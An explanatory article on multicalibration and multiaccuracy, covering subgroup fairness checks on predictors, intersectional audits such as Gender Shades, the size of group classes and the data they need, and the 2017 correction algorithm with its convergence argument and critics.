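# Multicalibration and Multiaccuracy: Accuracy Guarantees over Many Overlapping Subgroups

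## Background: checking a classifier group by group, and why overlapping groups defeat it

Multicalibration requires a model's predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, both in the whole population and within each of a large collection of overlapping groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed it along with a weaker requirement, multiaccuracy, under which predictions need only be right on average in each group. Both ideas belong to research on fairness in machine learning, though the problem they address is mostly statistical. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the number of groups grows far faster than the amount of data. A model can pass a check on every group its owner thought to name and still be wrong about their intersections.

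### Predictors and calibration

A predictor is a function that takes a person's recorded features and returns a probability for some outcome, such as a borrower repaying a loan or a patient returning to hospital within 30 days. The outcome is coded as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. We observe a person's outcome but not its probability, so the only way to check a predictor is to count how often the outcome happens in a group of people and compare that with the predictions.

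Calibration is one such check. Among individuals who receive prediction v, the outcome should occur in a fraction v of cases. Suppose a hospital's predictor sorts 1,000 patients into three levels of risk:

| Prediction | Patients | Readmissions implied | Actual readmissions | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 75 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 90 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 135 | 0.675 |
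| All | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 0.30 |

This predictor is right on average, since its predictions add up to 300 readmissions and 300 occur. But it is not calibrated, because its low predictions are too low and its high ones are too high. For example, only about two in three patients with a prediction of 0.8 are readmitted.

Calibration alone is also a weak requirement. If 300 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, a predictor that gives every patient a 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to help. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a lender could discriminate by assigning every member of a community the community's average repayment rate. The predictions would be calibrated on that community, but the lender would turn down its creditworthy members.

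Fairness researchers adopted calibration as a condition to check separately within each group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows, by summing over the score values, that if scores are calibrated within a group, its members' scores add up to the number of them who have the outcome. Calibration on a group therefore implies accuracy on average there, but the hospital table shows that the converse fails. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. According to the survey *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), the score's owner, Northpointe, showed that COMPAS met the calibration condition. The dispute concerned only two large groups, and both claims can be true because, outside degenerate cases, no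 score can be calibrated within groups and also have balanced errors across them.

### What a report by single attributes leaves out

As far as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues knew in 2017, researchers had applied calibration only to large, often disjoint groups defined by a few attributes such as race or gender.

Checking a procedure group by group is a much older practice than machine learning. In 1979 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and four other federal bodies explained how employers should check a hiring procedure for bias. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) contains the "four-fifths" rule of thumb, which flags a group's selection rate if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 60% of white applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants, the ratio is 75% and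 the rule flags it. If the employer hires 48% of Hispanic applicants, the ratio is exactly 80% and the rule does not. Employers could generally skip groups that made up less than 2% of the labour force. The agencies also said employers had "no obligation" to compare subgroups, such as black women with white women, black men and white men, although the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination. They reasoned that a procedure that was fair to each race and each sex was unlikely to harm a subgroup, but this was a guess about the world that the arithmetic does not support.

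Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, put the guess to a test. Earlier evaluations of face analysis had broken results down one attribute at a time; a 2015 report from the US standards agency NIST, for instance, found that nine gender classifiers did 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points worse on female faces than on male ones. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist provided the definitive skin-type labels on a six-point scale, which the two researchers split into lighter and darker halves. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial services that label a face as male or female. The error rates, in per cent, came out as follows:

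| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

In the rows for single attributes, the largest gap is 20.6 points, between women and men on Face++. The gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men on IBM's service is 34.4 points. Face++'s error rate of 16.5% on darker skin is far from the rate for either darker-skinned men or darker-skinned women, because it averages 0.7% for the men, as low as the service's rate for any group, with 34.5% for the women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits and at least 61% of each service's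 mistakes.

Image quality could have caused this pattern, because the European portraits were sharper. So Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the 437 South African members alone, whose portraits were of consistent quality. The pattern held, with Microsoft's classifier misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Small group sizes limit this check, a problem that will come up again. Only about 27 of the 437 were lighter-skinned women, and zero errors among 27 people is compatible with a true error rate of around 10%.

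Naming the group did lead to repairs. One vendor told Quartz that new software had lowered its error rate on darker-skinned women to about 3.5% on a similar set of images. But that result is little evidence of how accurate the software is for groups the two researchers hadn't thought to measure.

### Four cells

The single-attribute rows in the face audit gave some warning, but such rows can miss a disparity entirely. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people. Reports by race or by gender alone show no disparity, even though the classifier rejects all black women and white men. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme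 disparities when they trained standard models on real data.

The same thing happens with probabilities. Take 1,000 people, 250 in each combination of sex and age, and suppose that the outcome occurs at these rates:

| | Under 60 | Over 60 | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 of 250 (0.2) | 100 of 250 (0.4) | 150 of 500 (0.3) |
| Women | 100 of 250 (0.4) | 50 of 250 (0.2) | 150 of 500 (0.3) |
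| Both sexes | 150 of 500 (0.3) | 150 of 500 (0.3) | 300 of 1,000 (0.3) |

A predictor that assigns 0.3 to everyone is calibrated for men, because the outcome occurs in 0.3 of cases among men. For the same reason, it is calibrated for women, for the young, for the old and for the whole population. But it is wrong by 0.1 in each of the four cells. If a clinic offers treatment to anyone with a predicted risk above 0.35, no one gets treatment, although half the population has a true risk of 0.4.

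Such a predictor can arise unintentionally. A regression that adds an effect for sex to an effect for age will predict 0.3 for everyone, because neither attribute has any effect by itself in these data. Collecting data on more people doesn't help if the report only covers single attributes, because the marginal rates are exactly 0.3 and a larger sample would only give more precise estimates of them.

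Checking each cell separately reveals the error here. With 250 people in a cell, the standard error of its observed rate is about 0.03, so a discrepancy of 0.1 stands out. But checking pairs of attributes can still miss errors when there are more attributes. If a third attribute, such as smoking, swaps the high and low rates, then every cell defined by two attributes also averages 0.3, and the error shows up only in the three-way cells.

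### How many groups there are

Suppose that a dataset records ten attributes with four possible values each. A group here is a conjunction, meaning a set of people who share particular values on some of the attributes. To form a group from k attributes, choose which k to use and then one of four values for each, which gives C(10, k) × 4^k possibilities:

| Attributes combined | Groups |
|---|---|
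| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 720 |
| 3 | 7,680 |
| 4 | 53,760 |
| Total | 62,200 |

There are 4^10 = 1,048,576 full cells, which fix all ten attributes. A conventional report would have 40 rows, one for each value of each attribute. The rates for one attribute's values must average to the overall rate, so the 40 rows give 31 independent facts about more than a million cells.

Ten attributes is a realistic number for a hospital or a bank, and legally relevant categories alone can produce thousands of groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 intersectional groups for a European audit, even without age, from three binary attributes, one three-valued attribute for gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

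The groups also overlap heavily. Each person belongs to 10 groups defined by one attribute, 45 defined by two, 120 by three and 210 by four, for a total of 385 of the 62,200 groups. Correcting the predictions for one group therefore changes them for some members of many other groups.

### Running out of data

With 100,000 labelled people, a large dataset by medical standards, and all attribute values equally common, a four-attribute group has about 390 members. If the outcome rate is 0.3, the 95% margin of error for such a group is about 0.045, which is tolerable. But real attribute values are not equally common. If four values each occur independently in 5% of people, the expected number of people with all four is less than one. Full cells, which specify a value for every attribute, have an average of 0.1 members.

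Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, show that combining just three attributes can produce very small subgroups. Their test set held 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 subgroups, 8 had fewer than ten members and nearly half had fewer than 25. Analysts usually drop such groups or merge them into "other", so the report has no separate results for the people most likely to suffer from an unnoticed error.

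A group can be too small for a test to detect any disparity. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this a resolution limit and calculate it for differences in decision rates. If a classifier rejects 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before a test at the 5% level can detect discrimination. Error rates can require even larger groups, since a missed-case rate counts only people who actually had the outcome, as Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) note in *KAISEN*. They add that a clean audit may mean that there is no disparity or that the group was too small to test, and that the printed result looks the same in both cases.

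Testing every group separately also produces many false alarms. A perfect predictor, tested at the 5% level on 62,200 groups, would fail on about 3,100 of them by chance. Training the model to close every gap that appears makes the problem worse, because the model then learns the noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) treats this as a form of overfitting and proposes a training penalty that fades when the evidence for a gap is weak. This is sensible and protects the model's accuracy, but a group of six people will rarely provide strong evidence of a gap. Measuring small groups better helps somewhat more. Herlihy and colleagues pool information across related groups, so the estimate for elderly Hispanic women also draws on data from other elderly women and other Hispanic patients. Their figures for small groups are considerably more accurate than those from counting each group separately.

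Training a separate model for each group does not solve the problem either. With four-attribute groups, each model would have a few hundred examples at best, and each person would fall under 210 models with no rule for choosing between their predictions. Training one model per full cell avoids this conflict because each person is in exactly one cell, but most of those models would have no training data.

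One dataset can be used for all the groups together if the tolerance depends on group size. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's disparity by its share of the population and require the product to be small. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the very groups that fairness is meant to protect. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass. They are right about that consequence, but nobody could verify an unweighted guarantee for a group with six members in the data, so some allowance for size seems unavoidable.

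The guarantee also cannot cover every possible subset. One subset consists of exactly the people the model gets wrong, and, as Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect classifier would count as unfair to them. Protecting all subsets would require essentially perfect predictions, which cannot be learned from a small sample. The groups that a simple rule can pick out from the features fall between all subsets and a list of forty names. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) gives the example of groups defined by race, gender and two further features in combination, and most of the 62,200 groups are of this kind. The question is what a single predictor, trained on one dataset of realistic size, can guarantee for all these groups at once.

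## The 2017 definitions: accuracy or calibration on every group a simple rule can identify

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues answer by fixing a class of groups, C, in advance and requiring the same thing of the predictor on every group in it. The requirement has a weaker and a stronger version. Both compare predictions with p*(x), the true probability of the outcome for person x given all the information available to the algorithm. Nobody observes p*(x), only the outcome y, which is a coin flip with that probability. A borrower's p* therefore depends on what the lender has recorded.

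### The two definitions

Write f(x) for the prediction and α for a tolerance, such as 0.05. A predictor is accurate in expectation on a group S if

|average of f(x) − p*(x) over the members of S| ≤ α.

The weaker definition requires this to hold for every S in C. The 2017 paper called it "multi-AE", and Kim and colleagues introduced the name multiaccuracy a year later.

The stronger requirement is multicalibration. For every group S in C and every value v, the average of p* among the members of S with prediction v must lie within α of v, except that the predictor may fail on up to a fraction α of each group.

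The exemption exists because some prediction values will be too rare to check. In their algorithmic version, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width λ and ignore any bin that holds less than a fraction α × λ of the group. If α and λ are both 0.1, there are ten bins, and any bin with less than 1% of the group is ignored. In a group of 390 people, a bin of three people would be exempt. Since there are only ten bins, the ignored ones together hold less than 10% of the group, which is the fraction α that the definition allows.

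Calibration on a group still implies accuracy on it, with a tolerance of 2α, because the non-exempt members contribute an error of at most α to the group's average and the exempt members add at most another α.

A second parameter, γ, sets the smallest share of the population that a group in C may have. For the dataset with ten four-valued attributes, covering all the four-attribute groups would require a γ of 1/256 if every value were equally common. But the earlier group with four independent 5% traits makes up only 1/160,000 of the population, and no ordinary dataset could support a γ that low. The definitions can therefore cover a large number of intersections, but they give no guarantee for the rarest ones.

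Within a group, the tolerance is relative to the size of the bin. Otherwise, as *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains, a predictor containing no information could pass. Suppose the definition instead capped each bin's contribution to the error of the whole population at α = 0.05. A predictor could then assign each person one of twenty values at random. Each bin would hold about 5% of the population, so even completely wrong predictions could hardly exceed the cap.

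### The form in use since

Later papers mostly replace p* with the observed outcome y, which has the same average over any group fixed beforehand. The difference y − f(x) is the residual. Multiaccuracy then says that the residual is nearly uncorrelated with every test c in C:

|E[c(x) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α.

For an ordinary group, c(x) is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Kim and colleagues let c take any value between −1 and 1, so that a regression score can serve as a test too. Multicalibration adds a factor that switches the test on only for predictions in a given bin:

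|E[c(x) · 1{f(x) in bin} · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α.

*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) treats multiaccuracy and multicalibration as cases of one formula, in which a weight w(f(x)) multiplies the test. A constant weight gives multiaccuracy, indicators of bins of the prediction f(x) give multicalibration, and other weights give notions in between.

The hospital table from the previous section shows the difference between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. If the whole population is the only group, the residuals cancel and the multiaccuracy error is zero. When the test covers only predictions of 0.8, the expectation is 0.2 × (−0.125) = −0.025, because a fifth of the patients received that prediction and their readmission rate was 0.125 below it. For predictions of 0.1, the expectation is +0.025. In the table of sex and age, where everyone received a prediction of 0.3,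 the test for women gives zero but the test for women under 60 gives 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025.

These expectations run over the whole population, so they shrink with the group, like the size-weighted disparities of Kearns and colleagues. To turn the bound back into a statement about the group's own members, divide it by the group's share. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses a weighted measure of this kind. For each group it adds up the absolute errors over all prediction values, and the multicalibration error is the largest such sum:

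max over groups g of Σ_v |E[g(x) · 1{f(x) = v} · (v − y)]|.

For the hospital, with one group, the sum is 0.025 + 0 + 0.025 = 0.05. A predictor can no longer pass by scattering its predictions at random, because its many small errors now add up to a large one. The sum still discounts errors on small groups.

Both ideas had precedents. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that multiaccuracy is identical to a condition that Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan defined in 2009 for a different purpose. They wanted to replace an arbitrarily complicated function with a simple one that no test in a given class can tell apart from it. Multicalibration has a forerunner in the theory of weather forecasting. Dwork and colleagues describe work from 2003 that required forecasts to be calibrated on many sets of days at once, such as odd days,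 prime-numbered days and days that follow forty days of rain. That work deals with infinite sequences of days, whereas Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had to learn from a small sample of people.

### What calibration adds, and what more groups add

Suppose that every member of a group has a true probability of 1/2, and a predictor gives a 1 to half of them and a 0 to the other half. Its average prediction is 1/2, so it is accurate in expectation. But it gives different predictions to people with the same true probability, and if a bank lends on these scores, half the group is denied loans for no reason. The predictor is not calibrated, since only half of the people with a prediction of 1 have the outcome.

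Adding more groups to a multiaccuracy requirement may not help here. Dwork and colleagues note that a predictor that assigns ones and zeros at random will satisfy multiaccuracy for any class C of bounded complexity. A group of 1,000 people, fixed beforehand, will receive about 500 ones. Across 62,200 groups of that size, the chance that the average prediction is off by 0.1 in any of them is below one in a thousand. The predictor would fail multiaccuracy only if C contained a rule that reproduced its random assignments.

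The other example in the 2017 paper has the opposite fault. Half of a group is certain to succeed, the other half is certain to fail, and the predictor gives everyone 1/2. These predictions are perfectly calibrated on the group, like those of the lender who assigned a whole community its average repayment rate. But if some rule in C picks out the half that will succeed, the average prediction on that half is 1/2 while the true average is 1, so the predictor fails both multiaccuracy and multicalibration. To pass, it has to give nearly all of those people predictions close to 1.

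Calibration prevents a predictor from drawing distinctions that the outcomes don't support, and checking it on a rich class of groups prevents it from missing distinctions that exist. A lender can therefore still stereotype a community if its predictor is only calibrated overall, or sort the community's members arbitrarily if its predictor is only multiaccurate.

### Why C cannot contain every group

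Protecting every subset would require near-perfect predictions. Let A be the set of people whose predictions are too high and B the set whose predictions are too low. The errors in A all have the same sign and can't cancel, so accuracy in expectation on A means their average size is at most α. The same is true of B. A predictor that is accurate in expectation on every subset is therefore within α of the true probabilities on average over the whole population.

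Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who, once the outcomes are known, presents a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have overlooked their potential, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require the predictor to be calibrated on such a set only if someone could have identified it efficiently from the data at hand.

A group is "computationally identifiable", as the paper's title puts it, if a rule of limited complexity can decide from a person's features whether that person belongs. A group defined by a conjunction of four attributes easily qualifies. The ten-attribute dataset has 53,760 such conjunctions, so 16 bits are enough to specify one. Describing a random subset of a million people takes about a million bits, and a guarantee for such a set would have little meaning.

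The verdict on the same predictions can reverse if no efficient procedure can tell the group's certain successes from its certain failures. Dwork and colleagues argue that 1/2 for everyone is then the best available description of the group, although it is wrong about every member. They turn this into a general definition. Suppose a medical board receives patients' files with five-year survival outcomes, which are either real or simulated by flipping coins with the predictor's probabilities. The predictor passes if no board from a given class of observers can tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing is equivalent to multiaccuracy, up to small changes in the class and the tolerance, when the board sees only files and outcomes, and to multicalibration when it also sees each patient's prediction.

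The strength of either guarantee depends on C. In the table of sex and age, the predictor that gives everyone 0.3 passes if C contains only single attributes but fails once C includes pairs of them. Longer conjunctions or small decision trees would cover still more groups. If C contained every group that a polynomial-size circuit can compute, the guarantee would protect every efficiently identifiable group above the minimum size.

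Enlarging C never creates contradictory requirements, because p* satisfies all of them. The rules that define the groups also needn't use race or sex. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count this as a side benefit, because singling out groups by sensitive attributes is illegal in some settings. But if the features do not record race, the guarantee covers racial groups only to the extent that rules based on other features can identify them.

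### Equal rates across many groups

Kearns and colleagues, working independently at the same time, also wanted a guarantee over a rich class of groups. Their definitions apply to yes-or-no decisions and require equality between groups, whereas multicalibration requires agreement with the outcomes. One definition compares a group's acceptance rate with the overall rate. The other compares false positive rates, meaning how often the classifier accepts people whose true label is 0. Both use the size weighting described earlier, though for false positives it counts only the members whose label is 0.

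Kearns and colleagues also restrict their rules to protected attributes, and their auditor may not even know which other features the classifier uses. This suits an outsider checking a credit scorer that uses proprietary data. But the rules cannot identify a group such as "qualified borrowers in a poor community" unless protected attributes happen to define it.

The larger difference is in what counts as a perfect score. A classifier that rejects everybody satisfies both of their definitions on every group, so they look for the classifier with the lowest error among those that pass. The true probabilities always satisfy multicalibration, while rejecting everybody is not guaranteed to. However, the true probabilities can fail a test of equal rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the weather to illustrate why.

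Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of rain on each of ten winter days a year ahead, giving 0.8 for every day in city A and 0.2 for every day in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts were as accurate as one could expect so far ahead. The mayor of A still complains that her city's two sunny days were as sunny as B's eight, but were given a much higher chance of rain, which kept tourists away. If tourists stay home whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5, the false positive rate is 100% in A and 0% in B.

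She is describing a failure of balance, which requires people (or days) with the same outcome to receive the same average prediction in each group. No forecaster could have satisfied her without giving up accuracy. The sunny and rainy days in A looked identical a year ahead, so we should expect the average forecast for A's sunny days to match the average for all of A's days. Balance would then require the same average in both cities, but accuracy requires 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. This conflict arises even with only two groups and the weaker of the two 2017 definitions. It comes from uncertainty, since a forecaster with perfect foresight would make no errors and so would satisfy both conditions.

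Requiring balance on more groups can make things worse. In an example that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues borrow from earlier work, the strongest students in one population apply to engineering and the strongest in another apply to business. Even if the true chances of success are balanced between the two populations overall, forcing balance among business applicants, and again among engineering applicants, would hurt the qualified students in both populations.

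Equal rates are still a reasonable requirement when the decision itself is the benefit being distributed. However, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites evidence from 2019 that ordinary fairness methods, such as reweighting and adversarial debiasing, often meet their targets for single attributes but substantially violate them for intersectional groups.

### Objections

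The weather example is persuasive partly because nobody chose what the forecaster could know about each city, whereas lenders choose what to record. If a lender keeps detailed records on one community and sparse records on another, it will make sharp predictions for the first and predict something near the average for everyone in the second. Qualified members of the second community will then be turned down more often than qualified members of the first, and the predictor can still be multicalibrated.

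Hébert-Johnson and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using mortgages as an example. The bank may have made too few loans to a community for anyone to learn fine distinctions within it, or the recorded attributes may not be enough to identify its qualified members. In the extreme case, the only attribute is membership of the community, so no rule can split it, however complex. Assigning every member the community's average is then multicalibrated for every possible C, even though this is the stereotyping that the definition was meant to prevent.

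As a partial remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose collecting better features over time. The learner keeps its current predictor, adds the new features and the tests that use them, and resumes correcting. They show that this cannot go on forever, because each addition that exposes a significant error also brings the predictor measurably closer to the truth. The incentive problem remains, however, because a lender whose predictor passes the tests on thin data has no reason to collect more.

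Biased labels are a harder problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call unfair data the most important issue that multicalibration does not address. Suppose police arrest people in one district twice as often as people elsewhere for the same conduct, and a court uses arrests as a measure of reoffending. A multicalibrated predictor will assign people in that district twice the risk. A richer class C makes this worse in one respect, because the predictor will reproduce the bias more closely in each subgroup.

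The paper also responds to a criticism by Kilbertus and colleagues that applies to every fairness criterion based only on observed data. Calibration, balance and multicalibration all depend only on the joint distribution of features, predictions and outcomes. Two lenders could have identical records even though postcode affects repayment through flood damage in one case and through past discrimination in the other. Under any such criterion, both lenders would pass or both would fail. In response, the paper claims only that multicalibration guards against discrimination that enters while an algorithm learns from given data, and does not try to define fairness in general. The mathematics supports this narrower claim, but multicalibration alone cannot determine whether a system is fair, however large C is.

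Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further and argue, drawing on 387 reports, articles and web pages, that it is presumptively illegitimate to decide how to treat people by predicting their individual futures. Their examples include pre-trial risk scores such as COMPAS. Better calibration on more groups would not resolve their objection, because they dispute the use of the predictions as well as their accuracy.

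The remaining objection is that some injustices call for deliberate correction. Members of the community in the mortgage example may earn less because of past discrimination, and an accurate prediction of repayment will reflect that discrimination. A defender of equal error rates can admit that they depart from the true probabilities and say that the departure is meant to correct the injustice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment is sometimes right, but give the counterexample of a genomics company that predicts Tay-Sachs disease, which is rare in general and much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering the predictions for Ashkenazi customers to equalise error rates would help nobody. The company should not rely on ancestry alone either. Multicalibration would make it predict accurately within both populations, even if that meant more false positives among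 Ashkenazi customers.

They suggested applying corrections on top of a multicalibrated predictor, and later work made this practical. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows how to convert a suitably multicalibrated predictor into a classifier that meets any of a wide range of fairness constraints with close to the lowest possible error. The conversion needs no further labelled data and works for intersecting groups, whereas earlier methods of this kind required disjoint ones. An institution can therefore learn the probabilities once and decide separately which fairness constraint to impose.

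Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023), in *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, ask which corrections can be learned when all the data come from the unjust world. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B succeed today, and that the rates would be equal in a better world. Replacing each score p in group B with 1/3 + (2/3)p raises that group's average from 0.4 to 0.6, the same as group A's. This correction can be learned because it depends only on averages that can be estimated from the data.

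Adding 0.2 to every score in a group, with a cap at 1, is not a learnable correction. If everyone in the group has a true probability of 1/2, the corrected average is 0.7. If half are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, the cap keeps the first half at 1 and the average is 0.6. When each person appears once and nothing in the features separates the two halves, the data look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which average to aim for. The three prove that a correction is learnable, in the sense of multiaccuracy or multicalibration towards the better world, exactly when it does not depend on the difference between such cases. Equalising average scores between groups is therefore learnable, but balance, which equalises average scores among those who succeed, is not.

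## The 2017 algorithm, and why the number of groups costs little data but much computation

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave a procedure for building one predictor that meets all these requirements at once. The procedure searches for a group on which the current predictor is wrong, corrects the predictions there, and repeats this until it finds no such group. The amount of labelled data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the search time can grow in proportion to that number.

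### Find an error, correct it, repeat

The simpler version, for multiaccuracy, starts with a constant prediction, such as 1/2 for everyone, or with the predictions of an existing model. For each group in C, it estimates the average outcome from labelled data and compares it with the average prediction. If they differ by more than α, it adds the difference (outcome minus prediction) to every member's prediction and clips the results to between 0 and 1. It stops after a full pass through C without corrections.

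Multicalibration needs the same comparison within each bin:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width λ and put each person in the bin of their current prediction.
2. Take a group S and a bin, and skip the pair if it holds less than a fraction α × λ of S.
3. Compare the average prediction of the people in the pair with their average outcome.
4. If the two differ by more than α, shift all the predictions in the pair by the difference.
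5. Repeat until every pair passes, then replace the predictions in each bin with the bin's average.

A shift can move people into another bin, so pairs that passed earlier need another check.

Take the earlier table of sex and age, and suppose that an existing model gives everyone 0.3, that C contains the conjunctions of two attributes, and that α is 0.05. The last column gives the average of (f(x) − p*(x))² over the population, which starts at 0.01:

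| Group corrected | Prediction | True rate | Shift | Mean squared distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 60 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0075 |
| Men over 60 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.0050 |
| Women under 60 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Women over 60 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

Each correction removes an error of 0.1 from a quarter of the population, which lowers the mean squared distance by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025. Starting from 1/2 would also take four corrections, two of 0.3 and two of 0.1.

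These four groups don't overlap. When groups do overlap, one correction can partly undo another. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people are men under 60, 100 are men over 60, 100 are women under 60 and 400 are women over 60. The true rate is 0.2 for men and 0.4 for women at any age, C contains only the groups men, women, under 60 and over 60, and every prediction starts at 0.3. If the algorithm corrects the age groups first, it moves predictions for the young to 0.24 and for the old to 0.36, which are their true averages. Predictions are then on average 0.064 too high for men and 0.064 too low for women. Fixing that leaves predictions for the young about 0.04 too low on average. With a tolerance of 0.05 the algorithm stops there, but with a tolerance of 0.03 it would have to correct the age groups again. It isn't obvious that these repeated corrections must end.

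### Why it ends

The algorithm stops eventually because every correction brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities, even when it reopens a gap in another group. In the last example, the mean squared distance fell from 0.01 to 0.0064 after the corrections for age, and to 0.0023 after those for sex.

To see this in general, let δ be the average of p*(x) − f(x) over a group S, and shift the predictions of all its members by δ. The sum of squared distances over S then falls by

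Σ (p* − f)² − Σ (p* − f − δ)² = 2δ Σ (p* − f) − δ²|S| = δ²|S|,

because Σ (p* − f) equals δ|S|. Cutting predictions off at 0 and 1 can only help, since p* lies between them. Averaged over the population, the distance falls by δ² times the group's share, which is at least α²γ when every group has a share of at least γ. A predictor that starts at 1/2 for everyone has a mean squared distance of at most 1/4, and no distance can go below zero. So the algorithm makes at most 1/(4α²γ) corrections.

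In practice the algorithm has only an estimate of δ. If the estimate is off by e, the fall per member is δ² − e², so a correction helps whenever the gap is larger than the error in measuring it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow errors of up to α/4 and still get a fall of at least 3α²/16 per member. The number of corrections is therefore still of order 1/(α²γ).

For multicalibration, a correction may apply to a pair that holds only a fraction αλγ of the population. Such a correction reduces the distance by an amount of order α³λγ, so the number of corrections is of order 1/(α³λγ), or 1/(α⁴γ) if the bins have width α. With α = 0.05 and γ = 1/256, and ignoring estimation error, multiaccuracy takes 25,600 corrections and multicalibration about ten million. These are worst cases, in which every correction is as small as possible and applies to the smallest possible group.

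Neither bound depends on the number of groups in C. Adding groups makes each search longer, but it doesn't raise the limit on how many errors the search can find. The finished predictor is also compact, since it is the starting predictor plus a list of instructions such as "for members of S whose current prediction is in this bin, add 0.1". For multiaccuracy, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved this result in 2009. As Casacuberta and colleagues state it in their work on complexity theory, some predictor that consults about 1/ε² group rules passes every test in C with a size-weighted tolerance of ε, however complicated the true probabilities are. They add that learning such a predictor from samples may still be computationally hard.

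### Correcting an existing model

The same argument shows that, with sufficiently accurate estimates, running the algorithm on a model that a hospital or bank already uses raises its average squared error by at most λ. This error, measured against actual outcomes, equals the unobservable distance to p* plus the average of p*(1 − p*), which is the same for every predictor, so any change in the distance changes the error equally. Only the final step, which replaces predictions with their bin's average, can increase the error. In the four-cell example, the error falls from 0.21 to 0.20.

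Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that a large average change in the predictions must be an improvement if C includes the sets of people to whom the old model gave about the same prediction. The multicalibrated predictor is then closer to p* than the old model by at least the average squared change in predictions minus (4α + λ).

The paper's more general theorem shows that for any collection of models, some multicalibrated predictor has a squared distance from the true probabilities within 6α of the best model's. This bound is informative only for α below about 0.04, because predicting 1/2 for everyone already guarantees a squared distance of at most 0.25. At α = 0.05, for example, the allowance is 0.3. For a single existing model, the step-by-step argument gives a more useful guarantee.

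### Why thousands of groups need only a few times more data

All of this assumes that the data can reveal each group's average outcome to within a fraction of α. Hoeffding's inequality says how many people that takes. If n people have independent outcomes of 0 or 1, their average misses its expected value by more than ε with probability at most

2 exp(−2nε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²), which is about 740.

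With 62,200 groups, a 5% chance of error in each would produce thousands of false alarms. But the chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, however much the groups overlap. It is enough to lower each group's chance of failure to 0.05/62,200, or about one in 1.2 million. Because that chance falls exponentially as n grows, a few times more data is enough:

| Groups on the list | Labelled members needed in each |
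|---|---|
| 1 | 740 |
| 40 (single attributes) | 1,480 |
| 62,200 (conjunctions of up to four) | 2,950 |
| 1,048,576 (full cells) | 3,510 |

Adding groups requires little extra data. Doubling the number of groups raises the number of people needed in each group by about 140. The same person can also count toward many groups, since everyone in the ten-attribute dataset belongs to 385 of the 62,200 groups.

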